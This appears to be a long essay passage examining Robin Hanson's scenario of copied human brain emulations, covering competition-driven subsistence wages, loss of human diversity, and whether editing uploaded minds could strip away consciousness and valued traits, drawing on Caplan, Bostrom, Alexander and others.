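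The one-year limit in Caplan's question was realistic. Hanson hoped that ordinary humans would become retirees, protected by the legal and financial systems they shared with uploads. But fast uploads would live through millennia in a single human year. In an exchange also published on Econlib, Caplan calculated that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40 per cent for every human year. Hanson replied that he could not offer as much reassurance as Caplan thought he was offering. Even if humans survived the year or two that the age of em might last, he could say little about what would follow.

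### Does it matter what people are made of?

Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for the principle behind Hanson's remark. They proposed that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They compared denying this to racism, because they thought a mind's material had no more moral importance in itself than skin colour.

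The principle seems right. It means, for example, that an employer couldn't excuse cruelty to a worker by saying that the worker runs on a server. But equal status doesn't mean that one population can replace another without loss. Killing an identical twin is wrong even though the surviving twin has equal status.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in an essay on what he called the human prejudice. The essay is mainly about how humans treat other animals. Williams argued that people have no standpoint outside human life from which to rank the species, and that they don't need one. He thought everyone understands that being human is already a reason for someone to be helped. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. If a human found their reasoning sound and offered to help them, Williams thought it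 would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

Uploads are an unusual test of this loyalty because an upload had a human mother, has a human sense of humour, and may be someone's sister. It would be strange to treat her like one of Williams's aliens, although he could say that a human point of view depends on having a human body, with its hunger, ageing and births. His argument is stronger against artificial minds with no human past.

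Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten had much the same disagreement. One asked whether people who would care about an adopted child's future would also care about a robot running a copy of their own mind. Another pointed out that hardly anyone would find it odd to end a friendship with someone who wanted to replace all Chinese people with computers, and asked why it should seem odd when the plan covered all of humanity. Both have a point, because the first asked about a successor someone chooses for himself, and the second about a replacement somebody else planned.

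The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of attachment. He thought people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, for the sake of that particular thing, even if destroying it would make room for something somewhat better. A large enough gain can outweigh this bias. If a town demolishes a good old library and builds a slightly better one, it loses something that a comparison of the two buildings won't show. Hanson's scale doesn't capture this kind of loss either, because it compares the total value of one future with that of another.

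Cohen's attitude doesn't always favour the body, though. If psychological continuity is what matters, scanning a dying grandmother preserves something valuable that would otherwise disappear. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) even calls brain preservation followed by uploading a cure for death. Cohen and Williams give us a good reason not to hurry the last people with bodies out of existence, even if their replacements would be happier. But they give us much less reason to say that a world of eight billion faithful uploads, each with the friends and relations they had before, contains no humanity.

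### Three hundred people, nine billion copies

It would be harder to say that humanity had survived if every upload descended from a few hundred people, which could happen in an economy that copied only its most profitable minds. Caplan argued at Econlib that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and he expected the most robot-like to be chosen. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson answered that he couldn't see most of his book's details depending much on this, at least within the usual human range. He may be right about wages and working hours, but what remains of humanity depends almost entirely on who is copied.

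Suppose firms scan 300 people and copy them until there are nine billion uploads, and nobody else is left. If each person has thirty million copies, two uploads who meet at random have a 1 in 300 chance of being copies of the same person. But employers would be unlikely to want equal numbers of each. If the ten most popular people make up half the population and the other 290 share the rest equally, the chance rises to about 1 in 39. By that measure, the population would be larger than today's but only as varied as a group of 39 people.

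One of the ten is a surgeon with 450 million copies. Her husband is among the 290, so he has about 15.5 million. There are 29 copies of her for every copy of him, and all of them remember marrying him. Nobody scanned their nine-year-old daughter, and all 450 million copies of the surgeon miss her. The surgeon is unusual in having any family there, because employers choosing 300 people for their work would seldom choose two from one household. Most of the others have only memories of their parents, children and old friends.

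People speak roughly 7,000 languages today. Even if each of the 300 spoke two languages that none of the others knew, more than nine in ten languages would have no speaker left, and a group picked by employers would more likely share a few dozen. Recordings and grammars might preserve some of the rest. If only one uploaded woman spoke a language, it could soon have thirty million fluent speakers, all copies of her, but none of them would know a word that she didn't. Customs would be harder to preserve than languages, because a single person usually knows only part of them. She may remember every dance at her village's weddings but never have learned the music.

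Copying one person many times adds little value by the measure Hendrycks (2026) proposes in *Eigenism*. He treats identity as a matter of degree, and a person as a collection of pieces of information. In the simplified version of his formula, everyone who carries a given piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, so thirty million fresh copies of one person get a thirty-millionth each. Hendrycks multiplies each copy's wellbeing by its share and adds the results. If all the copies are equally happy, the total is the same as for one such person. He compares deleting spare copies to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact.

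This measures what the original person has reason to care about, which needn't determine what the copies are owed. Thirty million identical toothaches still seem worse than one. But it works well as a measure of variety here, since on the first morning the nine billion uploads together hold only what 300 people knew and loved.

Hendrycks notes that copies grow apart as they collect different memories and skills. After a few centuries, the surgeon's copies might include rivals, hermits and the founders of several religions, and new dialects would form. If variety is valuable whatever it consists of, new variety could eventually make up for much of the loss. Cohen would still count the old languages and families as lost, and none of the new variety would come from a childhood in the Andes unless one of the 300 had grown up there. A colony of 300 people with bodies would at least have children,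 each a new person, while every copy starts out as someone who already existed.

Part of the loss might be reversible. Another of Caplan's readers at Econlib thought a civilisation able to scan brains could also assemble a human genome and bring back biological people at any time. That would restore the species, but the children would grow up among copies of the 300. Chalmers considers rebuilding particular people from videos, writings and other people's testimony. He isn't sure anyone in the future would want to rebuild everybody, and wonders whether a bank account earning compound interest could pay them to do it. Scanning everyone while they were alive would be far more reliable. Storing a scan should cost much less than running it, but somebody would still have to pay for billions of scans that no employer had asked for.

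## What would competition do to the pay and numbers of people who can be copied?

Whether anyone runs a stored scan will depend mainly on what the person can earn. Hanson worked through the consequences in 1994 with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her husband, her paintings and her job, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her, so she agrees as long as the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own machine and repay the loan out of its salary.

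### Until the last copy only breaks even

Suppose it costs 5,000 dollars a year to rent a machine that runs the lawyer at human speed, and another 5,000 to power and cool it. (Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the two bills to be about equal.) Contract lawyers earn 100,000. A copy then brings in 90,000 more than it costs, so somebody makes one. The extra lawyer pushes the going rate down slightly, but the next copy still pays, and so does the one after that. Firms stop adding copies only when

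w = h + e

where w is a year's wage, h is the yearly cost of the hardware and e is the yearly cost of energy and cooling. Here that means a wage of 10,000 dollars. If machines run short first, uploads bid against one another for them and the rent rises to meet the wage. Either way, an upload who pays her own bills has almost nothing left over. That is a subsistence wage.

Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to drive wages down to the lowest that any of them would accept, provided there were too many of them to collude. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, even though there would be more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of the same person. Hanson grants that wages could stop falling sooner if no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. He doesn't expect that to last, because people willing to accept less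 would make more copies of themselves.

In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson writes that most of the extra pay for being clever, healthy or good-looking would also disappear, because firms could make as many copies of the most gifted upload as of any other. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, since lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

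How close wages would come to the minimum is less certain. The book puts almost all wages within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds exist. Another *Book Review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, asked whether that meant 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied there with a guess that 10 per cent would be typical. The difference matters because it determines how much time off an upload can take. If a year's full-time pay is 10 per cent more than a year's running costs, she can afford nearly five weeks of holiday. At 1 per cent she can afford less than four days, and at 50 per cent four months.

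Restrepo (2025) later derived a similar condition in *We Won't be Missed*. In the model, computers can do all valuable work, and each worker's wage ends up at or below the cost of the computing that would replace her. Pay needn't be low, though. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, human workers' total wages never fall below their old level, because a group of workers could always produce things on their own as they did before. This is less reassuring for an upload, who has to buy computing to stay alive, however expensive it becomes.

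### From a thousand to a trillion

If 1,000 uploads doubled in number every week, there would be about a million after ten weeks, a billion after twenty and just over a trillion after thirty. An economy that doubles every fifteen years, roughly today's pace, would grow by less than 3 per cent over those thirty weeks. Hanson expects an economy of uploads to double about once a month, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. That economy would grow about 120-fold in the time the number of uploads grew a billionfold.

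A standard formula for output, which Barnett (2025) uses in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives a rough idea of how this would affect pay. The formula is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. If a is less than 1, the wage falls when only labour grows. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a trillion uploads, about 300 times the current number of workers, would cut pay to about a tenth if everything else stayed fixed. If capital doubled every month, pay would have fallen by only a third in week thirty, but it would be below a tenth of its original level by week forty.

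Nobody would build a trillion machines on this timetable, since copying would stop once it was no longer profitable. But the calculation shows how briefly even extraordinary growth would keep wages up. Barnett thinks better technology might keep them up for many years, but he doubts that it could do so for ever, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Bostrom similarly notes that even if people colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow no faster than roughly the square of time. Over a hundred doubling periods, resources would grow 10,000-fold, while a population that kept doubling would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

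In an Econlib post (2016), Caplan calls Hanson's prediction that the economy would double monthly his "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning alone could prevent it and that there are hundreds of other bottlenecks. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the economy's growth rate. If he is right, there will be fewer uploads and investors will get rich more slowly, but the uploads won't be better paid, because the scarce machines they run on will be expensive to rent.

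### Why the last two centuries were different

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Better-paid workers would raise more children, and the children's labour would bring pay down again. Yet living standards have risen for two hundred years because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom gives two reasons why the population hasn't kept up. Human reproduction is slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. People also don't try very hard to maximise their descendants. For example, few men want to donate as much as they can to sperm banks.

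Uploads escape both restraints. A copy is a trained adult from the start, so the only delay is in building the machine to run it. Most people might not want copies of themselves, but a copy starts with exactly the original's wishes, so those who do want them soon make up most of the population. Hanson and Bostrom both mention the Hutterites, a religious group whose families have averaged nine children. At that rate a population more than quadruples in a generation, if the children stay and feel the same way. An upload with the same desire to multiply could quadruple her numbers in an afternoon if she had enough machines.

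Bostrom concludes that a state would very quickly go bankrupt if it guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely. If the payments started at 1 per cent of the economy's output and the number of claimants doubled every week, the bill would exceed total output within seven weeks. Even if output doubled every month, the state would last only about two weeks longer. If the number of uploads were fixed, the state could easily afford even generous payments, but it couldn't sustain payments of any size while that number grew without limit.

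### Short lives and slow retirements

Employers would mostly copy people who combine rare ability with a willingness to work for very little. Hanson compares them to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, and expects the copies of a thousand people to earn most of the wages. These people would also need an unusual attitude to being ended, because most work would fall to what he calls "spurs", copies that a firm makes at the start of the working day and ends or retires by its close. Many spurs would have a single task lasting about an hour. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, because nobody would pay for their evenings or sleep, but whatever they learned on the job would be lost.

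Alexander's *Book Review* describes a hospital that lets a surgeon sleep well once and saves her in that state. The hospital runs a copy until she tires, deletes that copy after the operation and starts again from the saved version. An employer could treat holidays the same way. One upload would be on holiday every day, and each morning the firm would make a thousand copies of him, work them for twenty-four hours and delete them. Every copy would remember a life of almost constant leisure, but he and his copies would together spend only about one in a thousand of their hours on holiday.

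According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson doesn't expect such copies to resist. In 1994 he wrote that some people would mind being ended no more than they would mind forgetting a party they had been too drunk to remember, and that selection would favour these people. It might favour them even if they were wrong to see it that way. A copy who gives up an hour of memories loses little if his life continues in the original, but everything if he is a separate person.

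Running faster wouldn't lift an upload out of poverty, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to speed. An upload who runs a thousand times faster does a thousand times the work but pays a thousand times the rent. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson assumed that speed was typical. A month would feel like most of a century, which is about how long an upload could work before its mind became too fragile to compete with younger ones. To these workers, a population that doubled every week would seem to double every nineteen years, and an economy that doubled every month would seem to grow by less than 1 per cent a year.

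Uploads can retire cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example, an upload has saved 10 dollars, and running her at human speed costs 100 dollars a year. At a thousandth of that speed she costs ten cents a year, which her savings earn at 1 per cent interest, so she can go on indefinitely if nothing happens to the data centre. But if the age of em is over within a year or two, she will have experienced only nine to eighteen hours of it. The 1 per cent rate is probably too low. If returns kept up with an economy that doubled every month, her 10 dollars would yield about 83 dollars a year, and she could run at more than four-fifths of human speed. Even then, workers at the typical speed would experience three years for every day she experienced.

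### Is it a good life?

Hanson thinks most uploads would be glad to be alive. Their poverty would mean working perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain, sickness, grime or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. They would spend their short leisure time in beautiful virtual places. He adds that almost all humans lived at subsistence until a few centuries ago. Caplan replies that no parent would feel better about a child's future on hearing that almost every animal had the same fate.

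The comforts are plausible because a virtual penthouse needs hardly more computing than a virtual cell, so an employer gains nothing by choosing the cell. But if the view from the penthouse distracts an upload from her work, an employer who removes it will do better than one who doesn't. Hanson says that virtual offices must not be too distracting, and in 1994 he expected selection to eliminate "frills" that don't contribute to long-term productivity. Free time is much harder to protect, since an hour with friends uses as much hardware as an hour of work. The review on the Bayesian Investor blog suggests that uploads might count as rich people with high living expenses, which seems a fair description of people who have luxurious surroundings but no free time.

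Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten uploads with the hunger and pain that Hanson says they can avoid. Hanson notes that employers hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them powerfully. Hanson expects slavery to be unprofitable because uploads' wages would barely exceed their running costs. If wages were 10 per cent above running costs, an owner who paid only those costs would save about an eleventh of the wage bill. But the small saving wouldn't deter an owner who believed that frightened workers produced more. An upload who is free to quit is safer, though not very safe if she has no savings and would lose her machine along with her job.

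Hanson's strongest point is that firms would copy people who already like working this way. Someone who would rather do mathematics than anything else isn't obviously wronged by doing it twelve hours a day, and her enjoyment is real even if it is the reason a firm chose her. This argument doesn't cover changing a person until she enjoys the work. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because people care about more than food, safety and jobs, which the citizens of *Brave New World* also have. Many of these uploads probably would have lives worth living. But a world made up of them might not keep what the rest of humanity valued, because firms would not have copied people who wanted long evenings with their children.

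### Owners and workers

In Hanson's scenario, people who own shares and property when uploads arrive become very rich, even if nobody wants their labour. If 10,000 dollars grew as fast as an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about 41 million dollars after a year. Caplan therefore thinks it is misleading to call these owners "marginalized", since they would be outnumbered but "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Hanson expects their wealth to grow fast but become a smaller share of the total.

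People with bodies and no savings would be in serious trouble. In the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise as computers improve, because machines make workers more productive. Eventually machines replace workers, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. An upload's living costs would fall along with those prices, but a person with a body would still have to buy food. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three, but stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

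Workers keep very little in both Hanson's and Restrepo's accounts, although Hanson expects a rising fraction of income to go to wages and Restrepo's model has labour's share falling to zero. The difference is largely in the accounting. Hanson counts an upload as a worker, who earns a wage and spends nearly all of it on hardware and energy. Restrepo counts the computing that does the work as a resource, whose earnings go straight to its owners.

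An upload who owns a good investment portfolio and refuses to be copied could live on it for a very long time. But copies usually start with nothing, so copying adds workers and hardly any owners, and the typical person soon works for a living.

### If copying were limited

The *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* suggests looking for the smallest change in Hanson's assumptions that would radically alter the outcome. A limit on copying is a good candidate. Suppose an enforced law held the number of uploads steady. Good lawyers would still be scarce, so they could earn well above their running costs and more than bad ones. The state could afford to guarantee everyone an income. Firms could no longer make new copies of workers each day, and would have to hire from a much wider range of people than the thousand they liked best. Investors would still gain, though more slowly. Uploads would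 still be free from hunger and could still retire cheaply by running slowly, since neither depends on copying.

The wage prediction assumes that uploads haven't organised to avoid competing with one another, but they might try to limit copying. Hanson thought in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep their wages up. This could work as long as no other family learned the same trade.

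According to the same review, the economic argument holds for artificial minds as well as uploads, because capital turns almost directly into labour with both. A law that limited only uploads would therefore protect the lawyer's pay only from her own copies. If an artificial mind could do her job, her wage would fall towards the cost of running that mind, which might be less than she needs to pay for her own machine.

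## Could uploaded people be altered until little of value was left?

A limit on copying would not stop people from editing existing minds. The contract lawyer might pay for an edit herself to keep her job, or her employer might offer better terms to copies who accept one. A long series of sensible edits could leave workers with no life worth having, or with no experience at all.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

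Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins with uploads making many copies of themselves. Neuroscience improves until engineers can isolate a single faculty, such as arithmetic, and connect it to faculties from other people's minds. These modules may need training before they work together. Modules built to a common standard combine more easily and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. Uploads then start renting modules, since they see no reason to keep their own arithmetic when a firm sells better arithmetic by the minute. They do the same with language and eventually with personal decisions, since a certified "executive module" could read an upload's goals and manage her assets better than she can. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually fall behind those who rent.

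Bostrom worries that whatever is left at the end of this story might not be the kind of thing that is conscious, even though no single step switches consciousness off. Most people assume that a multinational company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and a vast colony of modules might be like a company with no staff. A single module might be like the piece of brain tissue a neurosurgeon removes to cure someone's epilepsy, which nobody thinks is harmed by the surgery.

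The scenario assumes that a human-like mind is not the most efficient way to arrange mental abilities, but Bostrom grants that it might be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the same executive module. The cheapest worker would then be a set of modules with roughly the same range of abilities as a person. Bostrom refers to the economics of the firm, which goes back to Ronald Coase's question of why companies employ people instead of buying every task on the market. Coase answered that finding, briefing and checking a supplier also costs money. Similarly, a translator would keep her own grammar module if renting one saved her ten minutes a day but made her spend fifteen explaining what her client meant.

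Still, Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best arrangement only for human neurons. Nobody can copy a piece of living brain at will or connect it to someone else's brain with a fast cable. Engineers could do both with uploads. A mind would otherwise stay whole because of the effort needed to brief a separate module, but a fast connection would reduce that effort.

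The scenario also assumes that the more efficient arrangements wouldn't be conscious. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and Transcript of Talk on Can Goodness Compete*, compares consciousness in a very competitive world to holidays in a very demanding job, which an employer cuts if the work gets done without them. But he leaves open whether any intelligent agent that can model itself and reflect would be conscious. If every such agent would be, whatever did the planning would still have some experience, though it might not be pleasant.

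In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, everyone stays conscious. People enjoy jokes, sport, friendship, parenting and philosophy for their own sake, and the dispositions behind these pleasures also helped their ancestors survive and have children. Bostrom asks why anyone should be confident that these dispositions will remain useful. Perhaps the only work that pays will be relentless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This could happen without minds splitting into modules, if people with ordinary human appetites were less efficient workers than people without them, and if selection or editing could produce the second kind.

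Uploaded people might not find drudgery unpleasant. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he thought it unclear whether they would be happy working all the time. The answer might depend partly on whether happiness made them work harder.

Bostrom says he isn't predicting either outcome. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far. If life died out before producing observers on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, the few observers who did exist would still look back on a long history of progress, as people do now. That history is therefore poor evidence that progress was likely. And even if progress up to now had been inevitable, it could still stop.

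Scott Alexander was much less cautious in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was "pretty sure" that fierce competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, must eliminate everything that isn't as productive as possible. He expected love, family, art and hobbies to disappear.

### Who holds the switch?

Two years later, in *Book Review*, Alexander described how this might happen by degrees. He imagines a spectrum that runs from people as they are now to uploads with some leisure, then uploads with none, and then uploads whose minds have been edited. For example, Hanson suggests that uploads might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander expects this to happen almost as soon as the age of em begins, and points out that a high enough dose of an existing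 antidepressant already suppresses sexuality.

Firms could also give uploads the effects of stimulants. Doctors limit these drugs today because they are addictive and hard on the body, but an upload has no body, and a technician could apply the effect to only one region of the brain. If an edit went wrong, the firm could reload the worker from a backup. It could also test each edit on thousands of copies of the same person. Alexander imagines an upload who starts thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, and his employer raises his dose instead of dismissing him.

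The most extreme edit is direct control of the brain's reward centres. If uploads control their own, they can feel wonderful whenever they like, and leisure stops mattering. If employers have control, Alexander thinks the workers are worse off than slaves. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world that makes full use of such edits and an ascended economy, in which machines fill every role. The workers may look vaguely human, but they would think about nothing except their task.

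He is right that very little of what people value would be left in either world. But a worker whose employer controls her reward, unlike an automated factory, can be miserable for as long as the employer finds it useful. The far end of the spectrum could therefore be much worse than an economy with nobody in it. It could also be better, because generous use of the switch would, as Alexander accepts, at least produce a lot of pleasure.

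Hanson thinks Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he extends his point about breaks to other habits that look wasteful. A wandering mind can notice a problem nobody had thought to look for. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form. These habits spread because they once helped people compete, so Hanson expects firms to repair and reuse them rather than discard them and start again. He limits this claim to the early age of em and offers no long-term assurances.

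A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that even a small improvement could make an edit spread widely. If a firm could make an upload do the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, copies of that upload could take over a whole industry. Researchers who found the edit could become rich by charging 5 per cent of the copies' wages, so many people would look for such edits. Mind-wandering could well be worth the processing power it uses in the first year. But even if love were useful at work, competition would remove it once someone found a cheaper way to do what it does there.

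### Three hundred good bargains

Peter McCluskey, the investor who writes the Bayesian Investor Blog, asks how many steps the loss would take. He uses X for whatever people care about, which might be consciousness or fun, and considers two extreme cases.

In McCluskey's Case A, X disappears in one identifiable step. Everyone agrees on what X is and can tell whether an upload has it, so anyone who makes a copy without X because it is cheaper to run knows what she is giving up. McCluskey suspects that if people dropped X as soon as it became inconvenient, they never cared about it much. He compares them to people who fear that cameras steal souls but tend to lose interest in their souls once cameras are useful to them. This seems unfair to someone who would lose the machine she runs on if she refused, since people under that kind of pressure give up things they love. He worries more about losing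 something real but hard to measure, such as happiness. Farming may have reduced human happiness more or less permanently, and preventing that would have taken unusual global coordination.

In Case B, X consists of many small parts, and people lose them one at a time. McCluskey already leaves navigation to his GPS, and he imagines leaving his blog to an AI next. If someone can give up a millionth of what she cares about to double the rest, she will probably accept the trade, and then she will be offered another.

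An upload could lose most of her mental functions through a series of small trades, each of which she thinks leaves her better off. Suppose that in each trade she gives up 1 per cent of her remaining functions for a 2 per cent rise in income. If she measures how well off she is by multiplying her functions by her income, every trade leaves her about 1 per cent better off (0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01). Half of her original functions are gone after 69 trades. After 300, only about 5 per cent remain (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but her income has risen 380-fold, so by her own measure she is nearly nineteen times better off than when she started. At one trade a month, this takes 25 years of her time, or about nine calendar days if she runs a thousand times faster than a human.

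The formula is a bad guide because it assumes that someone who keeps 5 per cent of her mind can still get 5 per cent of the enjoyment from her money. Mental functions depend on one another. Someone who has kept her love of music but sold her patience and most of her memory for tunes won't get 5 per cent of the pleasure from a concert. She also sells whatever contributes least to her income, so the functions she valued only for their own sake will be among the first she loses.

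The income may not last either. If her competitors make the same trades, wages fall back towards the cost of running an upload, and none of them keeps the 2 per cent. After 300 rounds they all have a twentieth of their functions and are no richer, so by the same formula they are a twentieth as well off. The only reason to keep trading is that anyone who stopped, say at round ten, would be underbid by the others.

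Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this possibility to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with all the raw materials it needed to replicate. He moved some of the copies to a new dish and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and shorter strands copied faster. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, about 5 per cent of its original length. Sotala thinks human nature has lasted partly because people have been unable to edit their desires, join their minds together or copy their best workers. As technology removes these limits, he expects minds to be stripped down as the RNA was.

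The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way, because the RNA only had to replicate, whereas an upload still has to draft contracts or operate on patients. Competition would preserve whatever those jobs required, but it would keep the rest only if doing so cost nothing.

McCluskey offers "a little consolation" about Case B. The last of the million steps is just like Case A, since someone would then obviously be giving up the last of X, and he expects selfish incentives to exert little pressure at that point. But whatever remained of the person would be making that decision, and the earlier steps might already have removed the part that would have objected.

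### Refusing the trade

An upload who foresees this might refuse to make the first edit. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" that would let her experiment without accidentally losing herself. Before an edit, she would copy herself and authorise the copy to reverse the change if it judged that the change was for the worse. Running the copy for one hour a week would add about 0.6 per cent to her running costs, which even a worker earning 10 per cent more than those costs could afford.

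A pact like this protects her from edits whose effects she failed to foresee, but not from an edit she dislikes and needs in order to keep her job, because the overseer would also know that she has rent to pay. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that where wages are very low, people facing starvation will agree to extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise that they won't be left in abject pain.

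Refusing to be edited works better for uploads with savings. Carlsmith separates the labour that gets something done, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what those values are about. Similarly, a rich upload could keep her own mind whole and live on what a stripped-down worker earned for her. McCluskey, too, sees no large problem with workers that lack X as long as they stay under their owners' full control. If the worker can still suffer, though, the same moral questions arise about the worker. Most uploads, however, would be workers without capital, so the only minds they could edit would be their own.

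Bostrom expects that some people would happily give up their leisure to make copies of themselves. Even if most people refused, these copies could soon outnumber them.

### Would play pay for itself?

Uploaded people wouldn't have to give up play or art if these helped them compete. They might help, because many activities that seem useless work as signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so peahens can treat the tail as a sign of health that a weaker bird can't fake. Poetry, parties and expensive clothes may also show intelligence or wealth that others can't observe directly. Uploads might still need such signals to impress one another.

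Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might be able to prove their qualities using fewer resources. Banks already prefer account statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly and certify what it found. Third, a costly signal needn't be valuable in itself. Future displays might be less like music than like the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

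The doubt about auditing seems the most serious for uploads, since a computer already holds every detail of their minds. Some qualities might still be hard to inspect. For example, the easiest way to find out whether someone is funny may still be to let her tell a joke. But that signal would protect only the ability to produce good jokes, because if a module could write equally good ones without enjoying them, audiences would have no reason to pay extra for a comedian who enjoyed her jokes.

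In his *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) makes a broader case for optimism, though he is speaking about competing AIs. He points out that human values came out of harsh competition. Affection helps animals cooperate, play helps them explore, and anger drives them to punish cheats. Competition also doesn't always lead to uniformity. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which is one reason the ocean isn't full of a single kind of plankton. So Millidge thinks competing minds might develop something like friendship and fairness again.

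Millidge lists conditions for cooperative values that uploads might not meet. Minds must have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They must also be unable to calculate the best moment to cheat, because "don't steal" is a rule of thumb for those who can't work out every case. Millidge notes that much of this would change if minds could read one another's thoughts or merge. Uploads who share modules would already be doing this in part.

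One of Millidge's commenters makes a more basic objection. The commenter grants that it is useful for corporations to have reputations and keep agreements, but he doesn't care about a corporation for its own sake, and he thinks a world containing only corporations would be dead. Even if Millidge is right that trust and alliances would return, the things forming them might feel nothing for their allies.

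### Enjoying the work

If play isn't profitable, perhaps work could become enjoyable enough to replace it. McCluskey is fairly relaxed about the all-work scenario because he thinks designers could make minds enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He suspects that work is unpleasant largely because people evolved to care about the near future, while careers demand patience over decades, and he would gladly alter his own mind to feel more comfortable with long-term goals. He does see a risk, because even storing the capacity for fun would use some resources, and small disadvantages accumulate. At a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent per generation, minds that could have fun would fall to about a third of their original number relative to their rivals after a thousand generations, and to about one in 22,000 after ten thousand.

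Even if the enjoyment lasted, it might not make the arrangement right. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the case of robots. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve people. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees. He imagines artificial servants who are as intelligent as people, love their work, never have to do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like. He argues that creating even these servants would impair their autonomy, because someone would have chosen their desires to suit himself. He regards this as one moral reason against creating them, which other reasons could outweigh.

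Bales sets aside beings whose makers overwrite earlier desires, but one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Alfred Mele, fits an edited upload well. Ann is a student who works hard, while Beth doesn't but is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth until her mind resembles Ann's in the relevant respects. Both women now love hard work, yet it is natural to think that only Ann governs her own life. If that is right, we can't judge whether an upload's working life is her own just from the fact that she enjoys it. We also need to know how she came to enjoy it. Bales assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history in this way, and acknowledges that some philosophers deny it.

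Unlike Beth, an upload might consent to the change. The upload's consent would count for a lot if she had savings and was curious about the change, but much less if refusing meant eviction.

### Whose values should judge?

After the edit, she would probably say she was glad. Hanson asks people who dislike the age of em to take this kind of answer seriously. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares them to parents thinking of disowning a son who won't fight for his country or who works for a cigarette company. The parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values or just an opinion they picked up. Foragers often despised how farmers lived, and farmers often despised industrial life. Hanson advises looking closely at what uploads would enjoy, what they would be proud of and how they would criticise us. He doesn't insist that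 this will change anyone's mind, and says he couldn't confidently tell someone who still rejected them that they were wrong. In Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016), he describes himself as an expert on facts, not on values.

Alexander admits that his traditionalist ancestors would be as horrified by his world as he is by the age of em, but he objects to approving of future values in advance. He thinks people who claim to do this usually picture values slightly more progressive than their own, and get angry at anyone who describes a future with values they would find repulsive. He calls his own values "provincial and arbitrary" and intends to defend them anyway.

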